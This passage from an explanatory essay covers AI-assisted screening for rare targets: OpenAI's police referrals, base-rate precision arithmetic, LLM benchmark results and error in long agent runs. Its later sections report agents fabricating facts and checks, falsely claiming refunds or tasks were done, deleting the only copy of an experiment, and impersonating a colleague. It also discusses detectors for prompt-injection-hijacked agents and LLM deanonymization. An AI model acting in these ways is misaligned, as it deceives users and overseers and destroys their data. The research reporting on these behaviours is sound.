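The ban also failed, because OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed a second account belonging to the same person. The company found that account only after her name became public. A company that bans someone without telling anyone else may lose track of that person.

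Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had months to act on it, but they might have visited, found no crime and left.

### Looser criteria for calling the police

OpenAI has since made it easier for a case to reach the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, said the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, OpenAI said that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method or a time for the company to find such a risk.

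OpenAI seems to have started loosening the criteria after the ban but before the attack, though accounts of the case can give the impression that the attack prompted the change. O'Leary's letter, written in late February 2026, says that the company had brought in experts to help refine the criteria "several months ago". The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts banned under the old rule, which might have identified this one in time.

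O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today, but that judgment has the benefit of hindsight, since the user has now killed eight people. A fairer test would be to apply the new criteria to every account OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025 and count how many it would now refer. Five referrals would seem to be little burden, but if there were 5,000, nearly all of them would concern people who went on to attack nobody.

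A target, a method and a time are also the details that best distinguish a plan from a fantasy or an outburst. Dropping the requirement for these details lets OpenAI refer plotters who are careful about what they type, but it also means referring more people who were only angry.

After Tumbler Ridge, all the public pressure on OpenAI was to report more users. Four Canadian ministers met the company and told it that no community should have to face such a tragedy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Victims' families sued, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Needless police visits rarely attract such attention, so a company that adjusts its reporting threshold in response to publicised mistakes will tend to keep lowering it.

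O'Leary's letter also promised regular reviews of the separate threshold at which the software first flags an account. Lowering that threshold mainly adds to the reviewers' work, while lowering the threshold for referral sends more cases to the police.

### A billion users and a hundred plotters

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. Suppose ChatGPT has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If the software flags 90% of the plotters and only 0.01% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 0.09%.

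The reviewers must dismiss 99.7% of the 100,090 flags to get to 300 referrals. Even if they recognised all 90 plotters, the other 210 people they referred would be innocent. In Germany, by comparison, staff dismissed 59% of the automatic hits on air passengers.

Real reviewers would also miss some plotters, and how many they miss depends on how strict they are. The table shows three possible standards, again with invented error rates:

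| Referral standard | Plotters referred | Innocent users referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 50% of flagged plotters, 0.1% of flagged innocents | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Looser: 70% and 0.3% | 63 | 300 | 17% |
| Loosest: 90% and 1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

Moving from the strict standard to the looser one catches 18 more plotters and refers 200 more innocent people to the police, or about 11 for each additional plotter. Loosening the standard again catches another 18 plotters but refers 39 more innocent people for each one. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the ratio normally rises as the standard loosens, because reviewers with any ability to rank cases refer the most alarming ones first, and each loosening adds weaker ones.

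Some people would accept all of these trade-offs. If each plotter would have killed eight people, 39 unnecessary police visits may seem justified. That judgment assumes that the police could stop every plotter they heard about and that the visits did no serious harm.

Changing the software's threshold affects many more people. Suppose a lower threshold caught 95% of the plotters but flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The reviewers would have five more real plotters and 400,000 more innocent people to read about. If they could not keep up, they might miss more plotters than the five added by the lower threshold.

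The assumed false-positive rate is also stricter than it sounds, because it applies to each person rather than each conversation. If someone has 100 conversations in the period and each carries an independent risk of a false flag, the software can wrongly flag only about one conversation in a million to stay within that rate. OpenAI says it has improved how ChatGPT recognises warning signs that emerge only across several conversations. Software that combines more of a person's messages may catch plotters whom no single message would reveal, but it also has more chances to wrongly flag innocent people.

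The assumption of 100 plotters matters as much as any of the error rates. OpenAI's referrals may also cover people who make threats without a real plan, who surely outnumber the plotters. With 10,000 targets, the same software would have a precision of about 8% before anyone reviewed the flags. The share of OpenAI's actual referrals that are justified could therefore be much higher than in the table.

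### A team that cannot keep up

Reading 100,000 flags at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or full-time work for 32 people over three months. Each flag would still get less attention than a dozen employees gave the Tumbler Ridge account.

OpenAI has called its reviewers "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

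A backlog also causes false negatives, because a correct flag can't help prevent an attack if a reviewer reaches it only afterward.

OpenAI's long-term plan is for fully automated systems to detect safety problems, with only the most serious, such as threats to life, reaching "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". That would protect the privacy of most users, but a small team can cope only if the software sends it few cases. In the example, ten people could read about 31,000 flags in three months, so the software's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.003%. Unless the software became more accurate, OpenAI could achieve that only by raising the threshold and missing more plotters.

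### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose in its 30 October post which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

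The number of users screened is also missing. If it was a billion, OpenAI referred about one user in five million. Assessing the system's performance would also require the number of accounts flagged, how many of those reviewers dismissed and, above all, how many referrals the police found groundless. Germany's government publishes figures for most of the equivalent stages of its passenger screening.

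OpenAI does publish other counts. According to *Trust & transparency*, it made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation material in the first half of 2026, and received 28 emergency requests from governments for user data.

OpenAI may not know how many of its referrals were groundless, since the police don't have to report back. It's also often unclear whether a referral was groundless, because an arrest that prevents a murder can look the same afterwards as an arrest of someone who would never have acted.

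OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to murder his eight-year-old son and assault the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

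The Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show, for instance, whether he was writing a story or whether ChatGPT had raised an idea that he then asked about, but they could also make things look worse for him.

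The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to an innocent man spending 54 days in custody and losing contact with his son. Rijo's account doesn't establish whether the plans were real, so the case is weak evidence that referrals stop plots. It probably isn't among the 200 either, because counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the arrest around 20 June, before the third quarter began.

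OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

### Should companies report more?

American law allows a company to give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, and would have broken no American one. Van Dort argues in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the law should require disclosure in such emergencies, and thinks that without a requirement the public depends on each company's discretion. The European Union already requires large online platforms to inform the authorities of suspected serious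 threats to life or safety that they come across.

Van Dort bases the proposal on the American law on child exploitation material. Companies that know of such material must report it to a central tipline or face fines of up to $850,000. The tipline forwards the reports to the police. For threats of violence, a similar tipline would pass reports to a panel of experts, who would decide whether to involve the police.

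The proposal has advantages. Experts with no stake in the company would make the hardest decisions, and the police would hear from one body instead of many. A central body could also record how each case turned out, which would finally provide the figures needed to calculate precision.

But Van Dort suggests that companies report content "flagged by their algorithms". In the example above, that would mean handing over the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people to reach 90 plotters. The experts would have to sort through the same flags that OpenAI's reviewers do now. The comparison with child exploitation is also imperfect, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent message may be only a clue to what someone might do. If a company is fined for each case it fails to report but not for reporting innocent people, its safest course is to report almost everyone.

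OpenAI has warned that wider reporting could send the police to people who have broken no law. Van Dort agrees and adds that a sudden police visit can frighten someone and escalate into serious harm. That risk may be greatest for people in a mental health crisis, who are also more likely than most to type something alarming.

Wider reporting could also deter people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a doctor, and ChatGPT can point them towards support. In 2025 OpenAI gave a similar reason for not referring users at risk of suicide to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody knows how many people would stop confiding in it. Wider reporting could deter real plotters too, but they could switch to an unmonitored chatbot.

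Anthropic also makes these decisions. In October 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company told the local police. She is charged with making a written threat, so prosecutors' evidence may never show whether she meant it. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

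The argument for telling the police is strong when a user describes a specific plan to harm a specific person and a reviewer has read the whole conversation. It is much weaker for the vaguer conversations that a lower threshold adds, at least until OpenAI shows how its existing referrals turned out. Vague conversations can precede murder, as in Tumbler Ridge, but no one can infer from one missed attacker how many harmless users wrote similar things.

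For those cases, OpenAI has other options that do less harm when it is wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give users under 18 less practical information about weapons and will soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. A novelist whose chat ends without warning will be annoyed but can open another one. In April the company was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could alert if they seemed to need support.

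## Tests of language models on rare targets

OpenAI hasn't published how often its screening flags harmless users. Researchers who build their own test sets know the right answer for every case, so they can measure both a language model's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. Their test sets usually contain a far higher share of targets than a real population, but they can use Bayes' rule to convert the results to any base rate.

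### False citations in scientific papers

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and some authors leave these citations in. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Conferences now screen submissions automatically. ICLR 2026 rejected papers with confirmed fabrications but reported that its checker had a significant false-positive rate.

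Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well language models detect false references. They collected 2,526 references, 1,036 of them real, and made most of the false ones by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word or two of the title. Each model classified one reference at a time as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The main results come from 1,119 references, of which 54% were false. The last column of the table shows what the same error rates would mean if only 2% were false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

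| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

Among 10,000 references with 200 false ones, GPT-5.1 would catch 167 and wrongly flag about 4,000 real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch only 95 but wrongly flag about 490, so its flags would be four times as likely to be right. Gemini's likelihood ratio is 9.5, and GPT-5.1's is 2. By Pollanen's formula, a model would need a ratio of 49 for half its flags to be right, which is far higher than any of these models achieves.

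Gemini misses more than half of the false references, so it isn't the best choice for everyone. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 86 more of them but raise about 1,000 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra false reference caught. An editor who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute might accept the extra alarms.

The assumed 2% base rate may be too high for entirely invented references. GPTZero found them in 1.1% of papers, and most references in those papers were presumably real. At a base rate of 0.5%, precision would be 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.0% for GPT-5.1.

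An honest author's risk of a false flag is also higher than the error rate per reference, because the model checks many references in each paper. If Gemini's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one reference in 87% of papers with 40 genuine references.

### One model, several error rates

A model's false-positive rate can change with the wording of its instructions and over time. When Kim and colleagues tried four wordings on 150 references, the same model's rate varied by between 10 and 37 percentage points. They also tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 and found that its false-positive rate had risen from 7% to 15% and its sensitivity from 75% to 91%, apparently because the online service that ran the model had changed. An agency that tested a model in spring could therefore be using one with quite different error rates by autumn.

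The false-positive rate also depends on the material. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent for it to have seen in training. Most of the older models tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. The two Claude models' rates barely changed, but they may have seen more of the papers in training.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could make up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 99% of the false references, but its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 43%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, although no database contains every paper. HMRC made a similar mistake when it took the lack of a return-flight record as a sign that a parent had emigrated.

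A two-stage system worked much better. A conventional program first checked each reference against the databases, and a language model examined only those the program couldn't settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the system caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. At a 2% base rate, that gives a precision of 35%. These figures are a best case because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test.

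### When half the test cases are targets

In the test itself, GPT-5.1's precision was 71%, which sounds tolerable for a first check and would not lead a reader to expect 4%. Such test sets are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that detects hijacked AI agents, meaning agents that have followed malicious instructions hidden in something they read, such as an email. In the test sets that mixed targets and non-targets, targets made up between 16% and 86% of cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

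Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors at lower base rates. One had an accuracy index of 0.879, close to the 0.90 that the National Research Council assumed for the polygraph. About 80% of its alerts would be correct if half of all sessions were hijacked, but only 7.6% would be correct if 2% were hijacked, or about one real alert for every 12 false ones. The 7.6% figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

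Detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions also did no better than chance on another. A monitor built on a general-purpose language model ranked hijacked sessions well above harmless ones, though it had trained on neither collection. But with an open Llama model and the monitor's standard rule for raising alerts, its precision at a 2% base rate was only 9.6%.

A lopsided test set can make a useless detector look good. *VendorBench-100* (2026) tests whether models can recognise faked images, and 79% of its images are fake. One model scored 71% on accuracy and 0.83 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. But it flagged all 21 real images as fake and only 90% of the fake ones, so a flag from this model was slight evidence that an image was real.

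The gap can be far wider. According to *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, the language-sorting software mentioned at the start could have 99% precision on balanced data and still produce its 10 million false positives.

Recalculating for a realistic base rate helps only if the false-positive rate is well measured, which for rare targets takes many innocent cases. If a detector wrongly flags none of 500 innocent cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 innocent cases with no false flags.

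### Essays from before ChatGPT

Innocent cases are often hard to identify, because someone who hasn't been caught may still be guilty. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) avoided this problem for software that detects AI-written text. They had 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's deadline, so almost nobody could have used it for the essays from 2020 to 2022. Any of those essays that a detector flagged were almost certainly false positives.

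They ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both are specialised products, so their error rates say little about a general-purpose model, but the method would work for either. The ranges cover the three years before ChatGPT:

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: AI-written | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero: AI-written, high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
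| GPTZero: AI-written or mixed, any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: AI-written or mixed | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The false positive rate per applicant is several times the rate per essay because one flagged essay is enough to put an applicant under suspicion. The choice of label has a larger effect, since a university using Pangram would have wrongly suspected more than 20 times as many applicants if it had also counted essays labeled "mixed".

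In 2025, GPTZero's strict label flagged 56% of applicants. AI use had become so common that at least 97% of those flags were correct, if the label's false-positive rate was still no higher than 1.4%. If only 1% of applicants had used AI, at most 42% of the label's flags would have been correct, as would about 8% of the flags from Pangram's looser label.

Isley and colleagues couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they had no similar group of applicants known to have used AI. Old essays may also become a poorer guide if people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it.

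*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies the same idea to web pages that predate the GPT-3.5 models. The detector was set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged a larger share on the real web. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector.

### Newer models

In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) tested newer, stronger models than those in the citation test, on work much closer to population screening. They simulated a New York food delivery company with 3.4 million active customers and 81 million orders, and planted fraud among the records. AI agents searched the company's database and then acted, for instance by banning accounts.

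A simulation provides ground truth, because its designers know about every fraud, including those the company never noticed. Tomitsuka and colleagues score a list of bans by the losses it prevents, minus the revenue lost from customers banned by mistake. They also model how often honest customers share a device, an address or a payment card, because an agent is likely to mistake these customers for a fraud ring.

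Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 14 models but solved only 35% of the 210 tasks, which also include forecasting and accounting. The models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective. An agent that banned every fraudster along with thousands of honest customers would have perfect sensitivity but could still score badly.

Newer models can have high precision simply because their targets are common. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. The systems also reviewed copies with no planted errors, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the flags on those copies were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues call this share the false-positive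 rate, but unlike the usual false-positive rate, it depends on the base rate of errors.

"Clean" papers still contain their authors' own mistakes, and a reviewer can usually find something to criticise. For the leading systems, 3% of flags about general issues were wrong. Flags about mathematics were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, perhaps because real mathematical errors are rarer. Other language models judged many of the flags, so these figures are approximate.

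### One match in 10,000

By contrast, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found high precision for targets far rarer than false citations. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, they tested whether language models can tell that two anonymous online accounts belong to the same person. To know the right answers, they split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and treated the parts as separate accounts. For each query, the system took an earlier part and searched 10,000 later ones for the same author. The match was in the pool for 5,000 queries and absent for another 5,000, where the right response was to name nobody.

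The system can name the wrong account when a match exists, or name someone when there is no match. Let π be the share of queries that have a match. Write t for the share of those that the system matches correctly, m for the share it matches to the wrong account, and u for the share of queries without a match for which it names anyone at all. Then:

precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)u)

When matches are rare, the results depend almost entirely on u. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the system could keep 90% precision and still find at least 9% of the matches. Among a million queries with 100 matches, finding 9% would mean nine correct identifications and one wrong one.

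The system achieves this by abstaining. It scores each proposed match, and the operator accepts only those above a high threshold. This loses up to 91% of the real matches but removes a far larger share of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio has to be about 90,000, compared with 2 for GPT-5.1 on citations.

A ratio that high is possible because some people reveal a combination of details that fits nobody else. In a related test on film discussions, at 90% precision, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Fraud and violent intent rarely leave such distinctive evidence. A suspicious bank transfer may fit thousands of honest people, and a model that required equally high confidence before flagging someone might never flag anyone.

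The 90% figure is also very uncertain. It requires the system to wrongly name someone in at most about one in a million queries without a match, but the test had only 5,000 such queries. A single mistake among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so the system must have made none at the threshold used. But a system with a true error rate of one in 1,700 could also make no mistakes in 5,000 queries, and its precision would be under 2%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

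### A million candidates

Reddit has many more than 10,000 users, so Lermen and colleagues also estimated what would happen with a million candidates. They measured the share of matches found in pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, fitted a straight line to the results on a logarithmic scale and extended it. By this estimate, the method would find about 35% of matches at 90% precision. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the pool lowers the share found by the same number of percentage points, including the two increases between 10,000 and a million, which were not tested. A larger pool contains closer lookalikes, so the real decline could be steeper.

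The estimate also assumes that every query has a match in the pool. It comes from a stronger version of the system than the one-in-10,000 result, so the two findings together don't support a claim about rare matches among a million people.

In another test, the researchers linked LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. At 90% precision, the share found fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000, the largest pool they tested. Extending the same kind of line to a million candidates gives 45%. These users had publicly linked their two accounts, and the researchers removed the links for the test. People who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to find.

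Such a system threatens privacy more as it improves. A government looking for dissidents doesn't need to identify all of them, and no one who posts under a pseudonym can know whether they are among the 9%. Anyone the system wrongly names could be punished for something a stranger wrote. The cost is also low. An AI agent searching the open web correctly identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users, again with 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. It also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic published without their names. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data to make misuse harder.

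### Confidence and permission to abstain

Precise flags depend on a high likelihood ratio, which neither high sensitivity nor a newer model guarantees. Letting a model abstain improves the ratio if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues excluded the 10% of references each model was least confident about. This lowered Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate from 15% to 10%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 70% because that model was often just as confident when it was wrong.

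A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the citation test, the two Claude models' confidence was off by about five percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 30. Gemini still had the highest precision of the language models because it rarely flagged real references. Calibration helps an operator choose a threshold, but doesn't reduce false alarms by itself.

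A model's calibration holds only for the base rate at which it was measured. Suppose half the cases in a test are targets, and the flags a model makes with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. If only 2% of cases were targets, the same flags would be right about 16% of the time. To reach 90% precision at that base rate, an operator would have to accept only flags that the model would have given about 99.8% confidence in the test.

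The benefit of abstaining also depends on what the operator does with the undecided cases. The conventional program in the citation test couldn't settle 14% of references. Its false-positive rate was 5% if an editor treated those references as valid and 14% if the editor treated them as false. A benefit office that suspends payments whenever its model abstains would lose the protection against false positives in the same way. These figures describe a single verdict on each case, whereas an agent can build up errors during a long investigation before it reaches a verdict.

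## Confabulation and error in long unattended runs

An agent that investigates a person may take dozens of steps before it reaches a verdict. The simplest model of such a run assumes that every step has to be right, that each one is right with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent. The chance that a run of *N* steps contains no mistake is then

P(all steps right) = p^N

At 99% per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

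| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can therefore run for about ten times as many steps with the same chance of making at least one mistake.

### A failure rate that changes during the run

Real runs depart from this model in both directions. An agent can repair a mistake, so a run with a wrong step may still succeed. A mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the agent works from what it has already written. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat p^N only as a baseline and give a more general formula:

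S_N = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

S_N is the chance that the run has not failed by step *N*, and λ_t is the chance that it fails at step *t* if it has not failed before. Failure here means the whole task goes irreversibly wrong, so a mistake the agent repairs doesn't count. If λ is the same at every step, the formula reduces to p^N.

Suppose the failure rate is 1% per step for the first 50 steps. If it stays at 1%, 37% of runs reach step 100 without failing. If it rises to 3% after step 50, only 13% do, and if it falls to 0.1%, 58% do. A test that stopped at step 50 would show a 61% success rate in all three cases. A falling rate also doesn't prove that agents improve as they go, because the hardest tasks may have failed early and dropped out of the count.

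Recovering from errors can matter as much as how often agents make them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

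### What happens after the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied how often agents recover in practice. They collected 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. The agent worked at a computer's command line in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. Runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the kind of task, and the longest had about 200. Human annotators marked the first step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

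After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake. When they noticed one, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven. These detection figures are less certain than the others because language models judged whether an agent had noticed.

| | Software repair | Command-line tasks |
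|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a right one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Tasks solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Mistakes clearly cluster. For a given number of errors, this leaves more runs free of mistakes but puts more mistakes in the runs that go wrong. If each step's risk depended only on the step before it, the software figures would mean that about 4.8% of all steps were wrong. If those errors were independent, 25% of runs would be free of mistakes at 28 steps, the average length for these tasks. With the clustering, 43% are.

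The errors may cluster because a task is hard, rather than because one error causes the next. Wang and colleagues describe better evidence for causation from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models' later accuracy fell.

Feedback probably explains the contrast between the two kinds of work. In software repair, the agents failed to notice the first mistake in their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test often exposed it and a passing test confirmed the repair. On the command line, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check a fix. Agents analysing biological data tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unrepaired. A benefit claimant's file has no test suite either, so the recovery rate for software probably overstates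 how often agents would recover from mistakes in screening.

In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct, so a supervisor who read only the end of a failed run would usually find nothing wrong. Most steps in these runs were correct, so a correct-looking last step isn't evidence that the agents hid anything. About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so looking for one decisive error wouldn't always help.

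A successful result can hide damage too. One agent ran out of disk space while building software, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The build worked, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions of this general kind, three-quarters of them irreversible, although the two models that judged these cases often disagreed.

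### How an invented detail becomes a fact in the file

Suppose an agent is checking a benefit claim and can't open a letter from the claimant's employer. It writes "employer confirms full-time work" in its notes instead of recording that it couldn't read the letter. It later condenses the notes into a summary that leaves out where the statement came from. When the agent uses the summary to decide the claim, the statement looks like a confirmed fact. It will look the same to a second agent reviewing the same file, so the two agents' errors are correlated.

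According to *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), an agent can't observe the true state of the world directly, so it maintains a working picture. The agent plans each action from that picture, then updates the picture from its memory and from what its tools return. Once a false statement is in memory, it can influence every later plan.

Wang and colleagues traced how errors spread in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The error that caused the failure typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 25 runs (26%) it was a fabrication, meaning that an agent asserted a fact, search result or check that it had never obtained or carried out, or gave a tool a made-up input. In 74 runs, agents kept the error and reused it.

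Information that contradicted the error often appeared before a run ended. This happened in 68 runs, but agents acted on the information in only seven of them. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents usually made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief.

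These proportions describe only failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and no human checked its reports. Human researchers had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs.

A related failure can occur without any agent holding a false belief. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A screening system that failed this way could give a person a verdict that no agent had reached.

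Agents can also confuse or alter identities. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back, so anyone who later checked the directory would have found a false entry that looked official.

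*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents, gives further examples. After a slow page load, a web agent took the profile still on screen, which belonged to mike_chen, for Mark Johnson's and acted on it. Another agent, instructed "do not invent personal info", filled in a contact form with a made-up name and email address. When a website lacked a product detail that an agent had to retrieve, the agent made up a plausible value. These examples do not show how often such errors occur, but the study found that failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, made up a growing share of all failures as tasks became longer.

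Claude judged that a record of where each stored fact came from would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, and that returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35. In most of the others, the mistake was in the plan or the instructions, and the agent would have repeated it. Nobody has tested these judgments by rerunning the tasks with the remedies in place.

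### Reporting success after a failure

The most consequential confabulation may be an agent's claim to have finished a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026) calls this "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database shows no refund.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark scores only the final state of the database, so what the agent says can't affect its score. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (36%) they told the customer that the task was complete. If the agents also said this in every successful run, about 7% of their claims of success were false.

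| Task | Runs | Failures | False success, as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the device, which may have exposed or discouraged false claims. But this was the only setting that allowed such checks, and it also differed from the others in other respects. If independent checking is the explanation, secret screening lacks that safeguard, because the person being screened doesn't know there is anything to check.

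The share of failures that included a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. The two Claude models were at about 30–35%. All of these models are now several generations old. Because some models fail more often than others, a low share of failures doesn't necessarily mean a low share of runs.

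Advani classified the closing messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "unable". Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. A second test did not rely on wording, because its agents recorded success or failure in a database field. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a record, the agents had marked 76% as successes. That test used even older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it is mainly useful for confirming that false success isn't just a matter of how agents phrase things.

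### Why other models miss the failure

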